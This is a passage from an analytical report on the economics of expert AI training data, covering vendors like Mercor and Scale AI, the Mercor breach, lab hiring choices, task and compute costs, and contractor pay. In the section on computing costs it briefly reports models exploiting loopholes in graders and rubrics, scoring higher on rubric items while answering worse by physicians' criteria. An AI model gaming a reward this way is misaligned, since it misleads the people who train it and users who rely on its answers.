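If Mercor reached its 2030 target only by charging more per hour, a lab would save money by hiring an employee, even one no better than a contractor, as long as it kept her busy about three-quarters of the time. Mercor's customers would then have a good reason to leave. But Mercor could also raise its margin by selling the same dataset to several labs, without raising its hourly rates.

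The result also depends heavily on the hourly rate. At the $400 that recruiters were advertising for attorneys in October 2026, the threshold for *k* = 1 falls to 30%, or about 540 hours a year. The lower threshold favors hiring lawyers, but it assumes that those who can earn $400 an hour would work full-time at a total cost to the lab of $300,000 a year. Many would not, so *S* has to rise along with *w*.

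The calculation leaves out speed and secrecy, which several recent events have tested.

### Meta buys into Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's workers and methods changed little in the week after the deal, but Meta now owned nearly half of a firm that supplied its rivals.

Meta's rivals reacted within days of its deal with Scale AI. According to Reuters reporting in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025), Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year but was already talking to other vendors about taking over much of the work. Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, roughly a sixth of Scale's revenue. Microsoft was also pulling back from Scale, and one source said that xAI wanted to leave. Labs often gave Scale proprietary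 data and prototype products, and five sources said that Meta's competitors feared exposing their research plans.

Secrecy was only one reason for the move away from Scale. OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, but a spokesperson said the wind-down had begun before Meta invested (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). According to the company, it had decided over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more specialized data than Scale could provide. Its account was not entirely consistent, since its chief financial officer had suggested just after the deal that the two companies would keep working together. Reuters' sources also said that OpenAI had pulled back months earlier, and that Google had been trying to spread its orders among more vendors for over a year. The deal seems to have sped up a change already under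 way.

As theory predicts, labs stopped sharing secrets with Scale once a competitor partly owned it. Much of the work then went to other vendors, although theory might also lead one to expect labs to bring it inside. Handshake's chief executive said that demand had "tripled overnight", and a person familiar with OpenAI's purchases told Metz that OpenAI was relying more on newer firms such as Mercor. Foody said at the time that many labs wanted to hire their own data workers for security, though he stood to gain if they did, because Mercor also sold recruiting services. But labs could address their worry about Scale's ownership without hiring anyone, by using a vendor with a different owner.

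Even an independent vendor usually works for several competing labs, and its employees can change jobs. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) describes a suit Scale filed that September, alleging that a former executive had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies concerning a large customer, and shared them with Mercor when he joined it. If the allegation is true, he exposed the customer's dealings with Scale to another vendor, though the customer had nothing to do with his move. Hiring employees reduces this risk but does not remove it, because labs' own employees also leave for competitors.

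### The breach at Mercor

In spring 2026, a breach at Mercor seemed to confirm many labs' fears about vendors. A hacking group had put malicious code into LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI models, and Mercor was among the companies affected. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a second group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Unconfirmed reports said the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. Mercor confirmed the breach but did not answer specific questions about the group's claims.

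A vendor that serves Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta holds secrets from all three, so a single attack can expose them together. A breach of one lab's in-house team would expose only that lab. Employing the workers directly does not fully protect a lab, however. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through the same library, and a lab's own engineers might use that library too.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. The breach led to a class action covering more than 40,000 people. The suspension was still in force in late July, according to 茄子's summary. Yet Mercor's annualized revenue had reached $2 billion in June, about twice its level at the start of the year.

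Most of Mercor's customers apparently kept buying after an event that should have given them one of the strongest reasons to hire their own people. That is hard to explain if secrecy determines whether labs use contract firms or employees. Perhaps the labs concluded that the damage was small, or perhaps they found it too difficult to replace a firm that could staff a project with thousands of experts.

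### xAI's tutors

xAI has relied more than its rivals on employees. Kourabi and Patel say that it has advertised for "AI tutors", as it calls the people who train its chatbot Grok, since the company began. In September 2025 it dismissed at least 500 of them, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* quotes an email telling the workers that xAI no longer needed most of its generalists. They lost access to its systems at once, but xAI would pay them until their contracts ended or until November 30, about eleven weeks away. At about the same time the company announced that it would increase its team of specialists tenfold.

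General chatbot work is among the easiest kinds to buy, because many people can do it and vendors have supplied it for years. A lab may still have reason to employ generalists if it needs them every day. To decide whom to employ, it has to predict how often it will need a skill, and such predictions go out of date quickly in this industry. xAI needed its generalists only until it changed its plans, and then it had to pay for weeks of work that it no longer wanted.

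Employing the specialists is harder to explain, since vendors say short bursts of specialized work are what they do best. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) describes job postings that March for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to teach Grok about subjects such as distressed debt and mortgage-backed securities. Employing them makes sense because xAI was hoping to attract financial institutions as customers, so it could expect to need these people for some time. It was hiring comedians too, which may also fit the theory, since it would be hard to specify in a contract what makes an answer funny.

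The plan ran into trouble with recruitment, which vendors exist to handle. In June, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026) reported that the company had stopped recruiting professionals for this work. Drawing on the same reporting, *Elon Musk’s xAI Reportedly Pauses Hiring For Grok ‘AI Tutors’* (Bhowmik, 2026) explains that the personnel department could not keep up with the number of applicants. Sources expected the pause to be temporary. The managers in charge of finance and of medicine, law and science had also left, so xAI had lost some of the continuity that employment is supposed to provide. Even so, xAI kept its in-house team, which still included hundreds of experts a few days later, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

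### Mechanize's engineers and OpenAI's bankers

Like labs, vendors choose between contractors and employees, and most use contractors. Mechanize instead has its own employees make its tasks. It has about 35 people, most of whom work together in person, and expects a 40-hour week. Each task has one engineer who is responsible for it from the first idea to the final checks. New engineers meet a supervisor every day, and experienced ones once or twice a week.

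This arrangement suits the work. Somebody who took over halfway through repairing a grader would have to learn the task's whole history. Mechanize also wants a detailed explanation of why current models fail, to make sure that the fault lies with the model and not the task, and a buyer could hardly specify that explanation in advance. The company argues that careful work is worth paying for because a bad task wastes the expensive computing power that a lab spends training on it.

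The engineers do not have to be senior. In its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*, Mechanize asks for people who can program in Python and have no more than two years' experience, and it does not allow remote work. They learn the rest on the job. Because their most valuable skill is one the employer has taught them, this resembles what Williamson describes as an investment that pays off only if the worker stays.

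Mechanize's method is an expensive way to make a task. If an engineer cost the illustrative $300,000 a year and finished one task in each of 45 working weeks, each task would cost nearly $6,700 in labor alone. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though especially complex software tasks occasionally cost $20,000. The method therefore makes sense for tasks near the top of that range, or for tasks that Mechanize can sell to more than one lab. When a good enough task costs a few hundred dollars, hourly contractors will usually be the better choice.

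OpenAI's project with investment bankers is harder to classify. Fast Company Middle East mentions reports that OpenAI hired more than 100 former bankers to help teach its models entry-level financial analysis, and presents this as an example of AI companies hiring experts directly. But "hired" could mean as freelancers or as employees. If the bankers were hourly workers on a single project, the theory fits well, because OpenAI needed many people from one field to produce work that a specialist could check. Permanent jobs would be more surprising, because 100 bankers at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, which would make sense only if OpenAI expected to need new financial tasks from them year after year.

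### Recording employees at their ordinary work

Some companies have tried to get training data from people they already employ for other work. The company is paying their salaries anyway, so the data cost almost nothing extra. Recordings of their work can also capture habits that workers would never think to write down.

Meta announced the largest known attempt in April 2026. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded employees' keystrokes and mouse movements to teach models how people use computers. An internal announcement said that models still struggled with simple things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) quotes a statement that Meta's models needed "real examples of how people actually use" computers.

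At first, employees could not opt out. They worried that the system would record passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that they were helping to build their own replacements. More than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the program, as *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on June 22. Meta has not cancelled the program, but has indicated that participation would be optional if the program returned. It has not disclosed whether it trained any model on the recordings.

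Keeping the work in-house did not keep the data private from the employees' colleagues. The episode also shows why the limits Coase placed on an employer's authority matter. Meta's employees had agreed to do their jobs under the company's direction, but many clearly did not think this included being recorded to produce training data. A contract expert at least knows she is producing training data and can decide whether the pay is worth it.

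In August 2026 Elon Musk told employees of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, that Grok would learn from internal company data, including their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work*. Earlier that year, xAI had offered employees $420 for their own tax returns to help Grok get better at taxes before the April filing deadline. Bloomberg's *XAI Fails to Pay Staff $420 for Giving Their Tax Returns* (2026) reported that xAI had still not paid them two months after the offer.

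## How the value of expert workers is argued

A lab has reason to pay a lawyer many times a generalist's rate only if an hour of her work improves the model by that much more. The three main arguments that it can are that experts know things about their work that nobody has written down, that a badly made task wastes the computing power a lab spends on it, and that few people can still find a strong model's mistakes. Most people who make these arguments sell experts' work or are employed by a firm that does.

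### Knowledge that nobody has written down

In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue for Mechanize's way of working. They say simple examples from low-paid workers were enough for early chatbots, but newer models struggle with long projects such as running a large software system. Their main example is an infrastructure engineer, who keeps a company's computer systems running. A short test can check whether a system works today, but a good engineer also makes sure that it will survive the failure of one part, that it can grow, and that its settings won't slowly drift from what the company intended.

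Besiroglu and his co-authors call such people's tacit knowledge the bottleneck to further progress. They conclude that labs need full-time specialists who spend months on the same environment. They consider even highly skilled contractors unsuitable if they work only occasionally, because they lack "sustained context".

This argument leaves a puzzle, because an expert who can't write her knowledge down can't put it in a rubric either. Some of it can still reach the model, because people often recognize good work before they can explain why it is good. A lawyer may see at once that one memo is better than another and only then work out that the weaker one would annoy opposing counsel for no benefit. Vendors have their experts read several of a model's answers before writing a rubric, which can bring out criteria the experts would not have listed in advance. Whatever an expert still can't put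 into words is lost unless the lab also records which answers she prefers.

Vendors that rely on part-time contractors agree that expert knowledge is often tacit. Buteau's *lessons from brendan foody* quotes Foody, Mercor's chief executive, as saying that in many areas of law the right approach exists "more in the heads of experts" than on paper. But he draws a different conclusion about whom to hire. A lab wants its model to handle every kind of legal work, and no small team has done all of it. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he says that Mercor looked for experts with both real-world experience and a broad view of their whole industry. Practising lawyers can base tasks on their own recent matters, while a lawyer who left practice to write tasks full time would eventually run out of material.

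Mechanize seems to use "context" to mean knowledge of the simulated system and of how models fail in it, while Mercor seems to use it to mean knowledge of the profession. In software these largely overlap, because the people who build the environment also do the job it simulates. But a cardiologist's knowledge of patients is of little use in repairing a grader. Mechanize's argument is therefore strongest in software, which is what it sells, and Mercor's is strongest in fields with many specialties. A vendor can also combine the two by using full-time staff to maintain an environment and part-time practitioners to supply the cases.

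Very long tasks are harder to fit into part-time work. Mercor's contractors appear to average six or seven hours a week, so one of them would need nearly six months to finish one of its month-long tasks. Neither company has published an experiment that gives the same assignment to full-time and part-time experts and compares what a model learns from each.

### Experts, generalists and AI graders compared

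Better data exist on whether experts judge work differently from other people. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), trained writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers who had trained in graduate writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers chose between pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which.

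When the models were given only instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. For quality, their odds ratio in favor of AI text was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. Under the study's statistical model, this means they would choose the AI passage about a quarter of the time. The general readers somewhat preferred the AI text, with an odds ratio of 1.82, or about 57% of choices. Trained readers also agreed with one another much more. Their agreement on quality was 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.08 for the general readers.

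A lab could not have learned the trained readers' opinion by hiring more general readers, because averaging thousands of general readers' choices would only measure their own preference more precisely. A model trained on those choices would move away from what the trained readers liked. Whether that is a mistake depends on the customers. Most people who read fiction have no degree in writing it, so a company selling stories to them might reasonably prefer the cheaper judges. Customers' preferences are a worse guide in medicine, where a patient may prefer a reassuring answer even if it is wrong.

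Another result of the experiment is less favorable to hiring experts. The researchers trained ChatGPT further on the complete works of individual authors, at a median cost of $81 per author, including generating text. The trained readers then chose its passages over the human ones about 58% of the time. The model had picked up much of an author's style from finished books, without anyone explaining it. Labs can't do this so easily with legal memos or patient records, which are usually confidential. That may be why they pay lawyers to reconstruct matters from their practice.

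For simpler judgments, professional knowledge may add little. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. The three PhD students labelled 100 texts from each study, and so did 13 models. They also hired 165 crowd workers, who each labelled 20 texts. The people and models all used the same written instructions.

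In the seven studies where the students agreed most with one another, they averaged 0.61 on a similar scale. Every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 for agreement with the students. In the other seven studies, the students averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. Crowd workers did consistently worse than the models. The students had political science training but were not specialists in the 14 subjects. When five specialists labelled some of the texts from two studies, they did not clearly disagree with the students more than the students disagreed with one another. The crowd workers may therefore have done worse because they took less care, rather than because they knew less.

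After the students rewrote the instructions for one study, their agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 or more. This suggests that, for tasks of this kind, an hour spent clarifying the instructions can help more than many hours of applying them.

AI graders also do well at applying rules in medicine and law. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) compares verdicts on 3,000 examples from HealthBench, the medical test. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with one another, at 0.707 against 0.681 on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. A survey of legal studies, *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), lists a test of Chinese legal work in which AI graders' scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the type of task, while experts'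 scores correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.88. Results for one profession may not hold in another. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), an AI judge's agreement with experts varied with both the field and the question. When asked about accuracy, it agreed more with mental health experts than with dietetics experts.

Average agreement is also a poor guide to whether a grader is safe to train against. When Mahmoud and colleagues checked their medical graders against experts' verdicts on a similar measure, the weak grader scored 76.3 out of 100 and the strong one 80.2. But the model learned to exploit the weak grader far more, so a gap of four points at the start can become much larger during training.

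Generalists' ratings have lost value for a related reason. Reward models predict people's preferences, as the second model in OpenAI's 2022 experiment did. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that they already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best human judgments can improve them further.

Models do less well at choosing the criteria. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers in which the worse answer was often longer or better formatted. Annotators wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers. They were supposed to include requirements that the user had not stated, such as rest breaks in a walking tour for elderly people. Human judges picked the better answer 92% of the time with these rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by a model. A Gemini model scored 54% with the model-written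 rubrics and 83% with the human ones, which was also well above the human judges' score with model-written rubrics.

These figures probably exaggerate the usual gap, because the researchers chose pairs that would mislead a superficial judge. The requests also came mostly from general chat, coding and science, so the result is evidence for human-written criteria in general, not for criteria written by specialists such as cardiologists or bankers. *RubricRAG* (2026) provides some evidence for medicine. It found that models' health rubrics missed detailed clinical criteria that people had included, and that giving the models similar human-written rubrics as examples helped.

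A finance experiment had the opposite result from *RubricBench*. In *FinAutoRubric*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had experts write general guidance once and screen a bank of 200 common tasks, for which models had drafted the criteria. For each new question, one model researched the correct figures and wrote a rubric, and a model from another company checked every source and calculation. Three analysts compared the results with expert-written or expert-reviewed rubrics from existing benchmarks. Over 45 questions, they preferred the new rubrics 107 times and the existing ones 21 times, with seven ties.

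The analysts worked for the company that built the system. They were not told which rubric was which, but they could tell the two kinds apart by how the points were divided. One analyst used an AI assistant on every question. Lee and colleagues also did not train a model on the rubrics. Still, a simple request to the same model produced much worse rubrics. On one benchmark, these included the experts' expected figure for 32.5% of the experts' criteria, compared with 60.8% for the full system. The full system's share fell to 56.0% without the bank of tasks and to 41.9% without the automatic reviews.

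In this system an expert's guidance applies to every later question, so an hour spent writing it can be worth far more than an hour spent on a single rubric. The lab also needs fewer such hours, so its total spending on experts can be modest even when each hour is highly valuable.

### Expensive computing power

Even a small improvement in quality can justify a high price if a lab spends a great deal on every task it trains with. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, tried to estimate how much that is. They expected that within about a year a model would produce 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in a typical attempt at a task. They valued these at $15 per million, the price that customers paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, and assumed 64 attempts at each task:

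500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

Labs also use a task more than once, in research as well as in training the final model. Five uses bring the computing cost to $2,400 per task. Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab would be foolish to buy a $100 task and then spend $2,400 training on it, "like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari". They thought attempts in August 2025 averaged only about 100,000 tokens, which would lower the total to about $480, so they recommended spending at least about $500 on a task at that time.

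Barber and Denain cite the $2,400 figure alongside their own finding that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000. The two can be combined in a simple formula:

cost per usable task = (price + computing cost) ÷ probability that the task is usable

Suppose that half of the $200 tasks and 90% of the $2,000 tasks are usable. These rates are assumptions, since neither labs nor vendors publish such figures. If each task also requires $2,400 of computing, the lab spends less per usable task by buying the $2,000 tasks. Each usable one costs $4,400 ÷ 0.9, or about $4,889, compared with $2,600 ÷ 0.5, or $5,200, for the $200 tasks.

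With a tenth as much computing, $240 per task, the $200 tasks become the better value, at $880 per usable task compared with $2,489 for the expensive ones. The cost per usable task is equal when computing costs $2,050 per task. The last column of the table below gives the highest price at which tasks that are usable 90% of the time would still match the $200 tasks on this measure.

| Computing cost per task | Cost per usable task, bought at $200 | Cost per usable task, bought at $2,000 | Highest price worth paying for the better task |
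|---|---|---|---|
| $240 | $880 | $2,489 | $552 |
| $278 | $956 | $2,531 | $582 |
| $1,390 | $3,180 | $3,767 | $1,472 |
| $2,400 | $5,200 | $4,889 | $2,280 |

The middle rows use figures from a real training run. In his Sequoia Capital talk, Foody said that training an open model, GLM 4.7, on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks cost about $500,000 in computing, or $278 per task. At that rate, using a task five times would cost about $1,390, and the cheap tasks would still be the better choice under the assumed probabilities. Leading labs may spend more, because their models are larger and their tasks longer.

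Labs may also spend less than $2,400, because the price of Grok 4's output includes xAI's profit. Erdil and colleagues argue for using the full price because a lab could sell the same computing power to customers. That is right if the lab has more customers than it can serve, but training on chips that would otherwise sit idle overnight costs it much less.

At $2,400, the cheap tasks would become the better buy if just 54% of them were usable instead of 50%. Labs and vendors can also test tasks before training. On the same assumptions, ten trial attempts at a task would cost $75. If those attempts exposed every bad task, the lab would spend the full $2,400 only on good ones, and a usable task would cost $2,950 from the cheap batch and about $4,706 from the expensive one.

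The argument for quality is therefore strongest for flaws that trial attempts miss, such as a loophole in a grader that the model finds only after thousands of training steps. The formula gives such a task no value, but the task can do harm, because the model learns to exploit the loophole. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, training on medical rubrics raised the share of rubric items that the model covered but lowered its score on criteria written by physicians, by 8 points according to one AI judge and 28 according to another. A lab that discovered this only after an expensive run would have had reason to pay for better rubrics.

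The formula also treats all usable tasks as equally instructive, but a model may learn more from a long, realistic task than from a short one. With $240 of computing, the long task would have to be about 2.8 times as instructive to justify the $2,000 price. That seems possible, but there is no public measurement of it.

These figures give a rough value for an expert's hour, which rises with the lab's spending on computing. Suppose each task takes ten hours to make, a generalist's work costs $20 an hour, and only an expert can make a task that has a 90% chance of being usable. A lab that spends $2,400 on computing per task could pay up to $228 an hour for the expert, including the vendor's share. A lab that spends $240 could pay only $55, about a quarter as much.

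Erdil and colleagues at Mechanize predicted that labs would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task on their main models. A year later, Foody gave $2,000 per task as an example of what a customer might pay for legal environments, and said that Mercor's prices ranged from $50 to $10,000. The forecast looks roughly right for the upper part of the market. But Erdil and colleagues also expected labs to shift from contractors to full-time experts, and prices rose without that change, since Mercor uses contractors to produce its $2,000 tasks.

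### Scarce judgment

According to the scarcity argument, expert workers are valuable because people who can still test the best models are becoming harder to find. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) develops this argument for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Much of it also applies to training, because a task that a model always passes can't help researchers rank it against other models or improve it.

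Their model describes how much a test item helps to distinguish between leading AI models:

usefulness = *φ*(difficulty − ability of the best models) × (1 − exposure)

*φ* is highest when its argument is zero, so an item is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. Exposure runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the item has leaked into training data or developers have tuned their models to pass it. The validity of the whole test is the sum of its items, weighted by importance. The random error in a model's score is inversely proportional to validity, so halving validity quadruples the variance of that error.

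Replacement items have to be harder, and Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of an item rises with its difficulty at an increasing rate. An item's author must know a field deeply, handle cases that no rule covers, understand how models fail and know how to write a fair question. Esposito and Zhang call people with all these skills "the evaluative 1%" and think that ten thousand less expert people could not replace a hundred of them.

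The model assumes the increasing rate rather than estimating it. That assumption could fail if better tools made experts more productive as fast as the tasks became harder. Foody says an AI assistant makes experts much more efficient at writing tasks and rubrics. The supply of experts can also grow. Mechanize trains junior programmers to find models' weaknesses, so at least in software, some of this skill does not take a career to learn.

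Esposito and Zhang's evidence of scarcity is pay data from micro1, a data vendor, on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. They earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than they reported earning in their main jobs. This premium was 35 to 50% in the upper quartile of task difficulty and rare credentials, and close to zero for routine tasks. After controlling for field, credentials and experience, the researchers found that the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

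The best-paid work also fits the argument. Lawyers earned the largest premiums for interpreting statutes and analysing questions that no precedent settles, and doctors earned them for cases with unusual symptoms. The pay gap between hard and easy tasks remained large after Esposito and Zhang accounted for completion time, so longer hours do not explain it.

The analysis does not control for who chose to join micro1 or who got the hard tasks, so selection might explain some of the pay premium. If micro1 gives its hardest work to its best people, some of the 28 points reflects their ability rather than the difficulty of the work. Professionals whose main jobs pay badly for their skills also have the most reason to sign up, which would raise the average premium. Contractors usually have to pay for their own insurance and holidays and may have gaps between projects, so 20% more per hour is not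 necessarily a better deal.

Esposito is chief economist at micro1, the company that supplied the data. The company uses similar figures to promote its business. In a January post, micro1 (2026) wrote that more than 1,000 lawyers on its platform earned about 20% more on average than in traditional law firm roles. The detailed study of the pay data was still in preparation when *The Benchmark Ceiling* appeared.

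Even at face value, the premiums are modest compared with the claim they are meant to support. A lawyer who earns $100 an hour in her main job would earn $135 to $150 for the scarcest kind of work, a smaller premium than one would expect if a hundred such people were worth more than ten thousand others. The figures also don't show that costs are rising ever faster, because they compare easy and hard tasks within one dataset. Testing that claim would require tracking, over several years, the cost of tasks near the limit of what the best models can do.

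Foody and Hiremath write in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy* that the bottleneck is human intelligence, not computing, whereas the founder who spoke to Barber and Denain had more trouble managing experts than finding them. Both could be right if many people have professional knowledge but few can turn it into a good task. In that case, a medical degree alone should not raise a worker's pay much.

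### Value to the lab, wages and social worth

An hour of an expert's work can be worth $228 to a lab, earn her $100 and benefit the public by a quite different amount. The $228 is the most the lab would pay for that hour rather than go without it. It depends on how much her work improves the model, how much the lab spends on computing and how many times it can use the work. A rubric is a nonrival good, meaning that one training run does not use it up, so it can keep producing value long after she has been paid.

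A lawyer's wage depends on her alternatives and on how many other people could do the same work. If a hundred equally good lawyers would accept $100 an hour, a lab has little reason to offer $228. Wages also reflect how much one more expert would add. The first few hundred tax tasks might greatly improve a model's advice, while the ten-thousandth barely changes it. The lawyers who write the early tasks could still earn the same rate as those who write the later ones.

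Foody describes two ways Mercor sets prices. One starts from what an improvement is worth to the customer. He guessed, for example, that Nvidia would pay a billion dollars to have a leading open model. The other starts from cost, such as ten hours at $150, and adds a margin that depends on how advanced and unusual the task is. So when a task becomes more valuable to a lab, the vendor can raise its margin without paying the expert more.

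The social value of work includes benefits to people who never pay for it. Esposito and Zhang point out that a good public test helps regulators, hospitals and rival developers as well as the organization that made it. If a test item is worth $10,000 to all of them together but its maker can capture only a fifth of that, the maker will spend no more than $2,000 on it, even if a better item costing $5,000 would be worth making. They conclude that private firms invest too little in valid tests, and they acknowledge that micro1's wages do not measure the full social value of the work.

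A lab can also pay an expert more than the work is worth to the public. For example, it may pay for tasks that raise its score on a well-known leaderboard and win customers from a rival whose model is just as good. Esposito and Zhang expect firms to push for tests that favor their own models. An expert who helps with that may earn as much as one who finds a dangerous error in a model's medical advice.

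Society also loses whatever the expert would otherwise have done with the hour. That loss is small, apart from her rest, if she would have watched television. But if she is one of the few doctors in a rural district and cuts her clinic hours to write rubrics, her patients get less care, and neither her wage nor the lab's accounts reflect that loss.

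## What the work pays and who receives the money

Vendors compete for experts by advertising hourly rates. A listing includes the rate offered for one kind of work, but not how many paid hours a contractor will get or how much unpaid time the work involves.

### What vendors advertise

The rates for attorneys, physicists and engineers in the table below come from PYMNTS, which cited a Bloomberg report. InvestmentNews' *Your colleagues may be teaching AI how to replace you* (2026) took the rate for financial advisers from a Mercor listing, and Fortune (2026) took its figures from Mercor's careers page. The medical figures come from *The AI Training Rate Card*, in which the job board AITraining.jobs calculates each vendor's median advertised rate.

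| Worker | Advertised hourly rate | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Doctor or nurse | $37 to $180, depending on the vendor | December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
| Finance expert | Up to $150 | January 2026 | Fortune |
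| Financial adviser | $90 to $150 | July 2026 | InvestmentNews |
| Copywriter | From $45 | Reported October 2026 | 凤凰网 |
| Bilingual expert | From $10 | January 2026 | Fortune |

Advertised rates for the same profession vary widely between vendors. On December 4, 2026, the median advertised rate for legal work was $141 at IXO and $20 at RWS TrainAI Community. For finance and accounting, it was $180 at Surge AI and $18 at Volga Partners. Location explains part of the variation, because the listings cover many countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying vendor in a typical category advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In mathematics and science, for example, AfterQuery's median was $114 and Invisible's was $37. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects harder work or stricter requirements, since one category can include both a bookkeeper and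 a surgeon.

Some listings pay by the task, so the hourly wage depends on how fast the expert works. For one of them, Mercor's *Civil Rights Attorney*, a lawyer recreates the folders she uses every day, including pleadings, case summaries and email threads. A legal job site showed the pay as $1,750 to $2,150 an hour, but according to the job description, that is the pay per task. A lawyer who finished in about five hours would earn around $400 an hour, while one who took 40 hours would earn $44 to $54 an hour.

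### What contractors earn

Mercor's published average pay was $86 an hour in January, according to Fortune. Mercor has since raised the figure to $90. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives an average of $110 for October.

Mercor's other figures make an average of this size believable. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, and Foody reported 2.5 million expert hours for the second quarter. If half of the revenue came in that quarter, customers paid about $123 per hour of expert work. Contractors would have received about $82 of that, assuming their pay was Mercor's only direct cost. Revenue was growing fast, so the second quarter probably brought in more than half. If it brought in 60%, contractors would have received about $99 per hour.

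Average pay can be much higher than what most people earn. If eight contractors are paid $50 an hour and two are paid $250, the average is $90, almost twice what most of them earn. EconoTimes describes a radiologist who made about as much in an hour of data work as another contractor made in a week. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*, a guide for job seekers, puts the average for AI trainers in general at about $31 an hour, with a range from $12 to more than $200.

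Weekly income depends on hours as well as rates. In May, Mercor paid $2 million a day to 30,000 active contractors, an average of about $470 a week each. In August it reported paying $4 million a day, which would average about $930 a week, or less if the number of contractors had also grown. Either amount is substantial for a lawyer working a few evenings, but hard to live on in an expensive city as her only income, particularly if the work stops without warning.

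Pay for staff experts is much less well documented. A contract expert who earned $90 an hour for 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year, would make $172,800. An employee could be as well off on a lower salary, because her employer would pay for her holidays and usually much of her health insurance. But few contractors seem to get close to 40 hours every week.

### Where a lab's dollar goes

The best evidence of how a vendor divides its revenue is Mercor's gross margin, the share left after direct costs, which are mainly contractors' pay. The margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, so direct costs fell from about 73 cents of each dollar labs paid to about 67 cents. Mercor's reported daily payments imply a similar share, so contractors probably receive roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of what labs pay.

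The person who writes a task receives less than that, because other contractors review it. Suppose a lawyer spends ten hours on a task and reviewers spend three, all at $90 an hour. Their pay totals $1,170, so with a 33% margin the lab pays about $1,746. The lawyer receives 52 cents of each dollar the lab pays, and the reviewers receive 15. If the reviewers also need ten hours because the instructions are poor, the lawyer's share falls to about 34 cents, although she still earns $900.

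Mercor also has to pay for recruitment out of its 33 cents. By February 2025 it had evaluated 468,000 applicants, using video interviews that Contrary Research says last 20 minutes. That would be 156,000 hours of interviews. Mercor avoids most of that expense by having an AI conduct them, but it still has to find applicants and check their backgrounds. Katya, the former journalist who wrote chatbot answers for Mercor, found the company through a post by another firm, Crossing Hurdles, which presumably charges for its help.

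Mercor also pays employees who manage projects and build software. Assuming each of its roughly 400 employees costs $300,000 a year, the total would be $120 million, or six cents of each dollar at annualized revenue of $2 billion. The remaining 27 cents would have to cover computing, sales, legal bills and all other expenses. On these assumptions Mercor would have a lot left for growth or profit, though the breach of its systems this spring may have been expensive.

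Some of these costs rise more slowly than revenue because Mercor reuses interviews and can sell a dataset more than once, so its margin could keep rising even if it never cut anyone's hourly rate. This seems to be roughly what has happened so far, since contractors' average pay has risen while their share of revenue has fallen.

### The effective wage

The advertised rate applies only to paid hours. A contractor's effective wage also counts the time she spends on interviews, unpaid tests, training and waiting for work:

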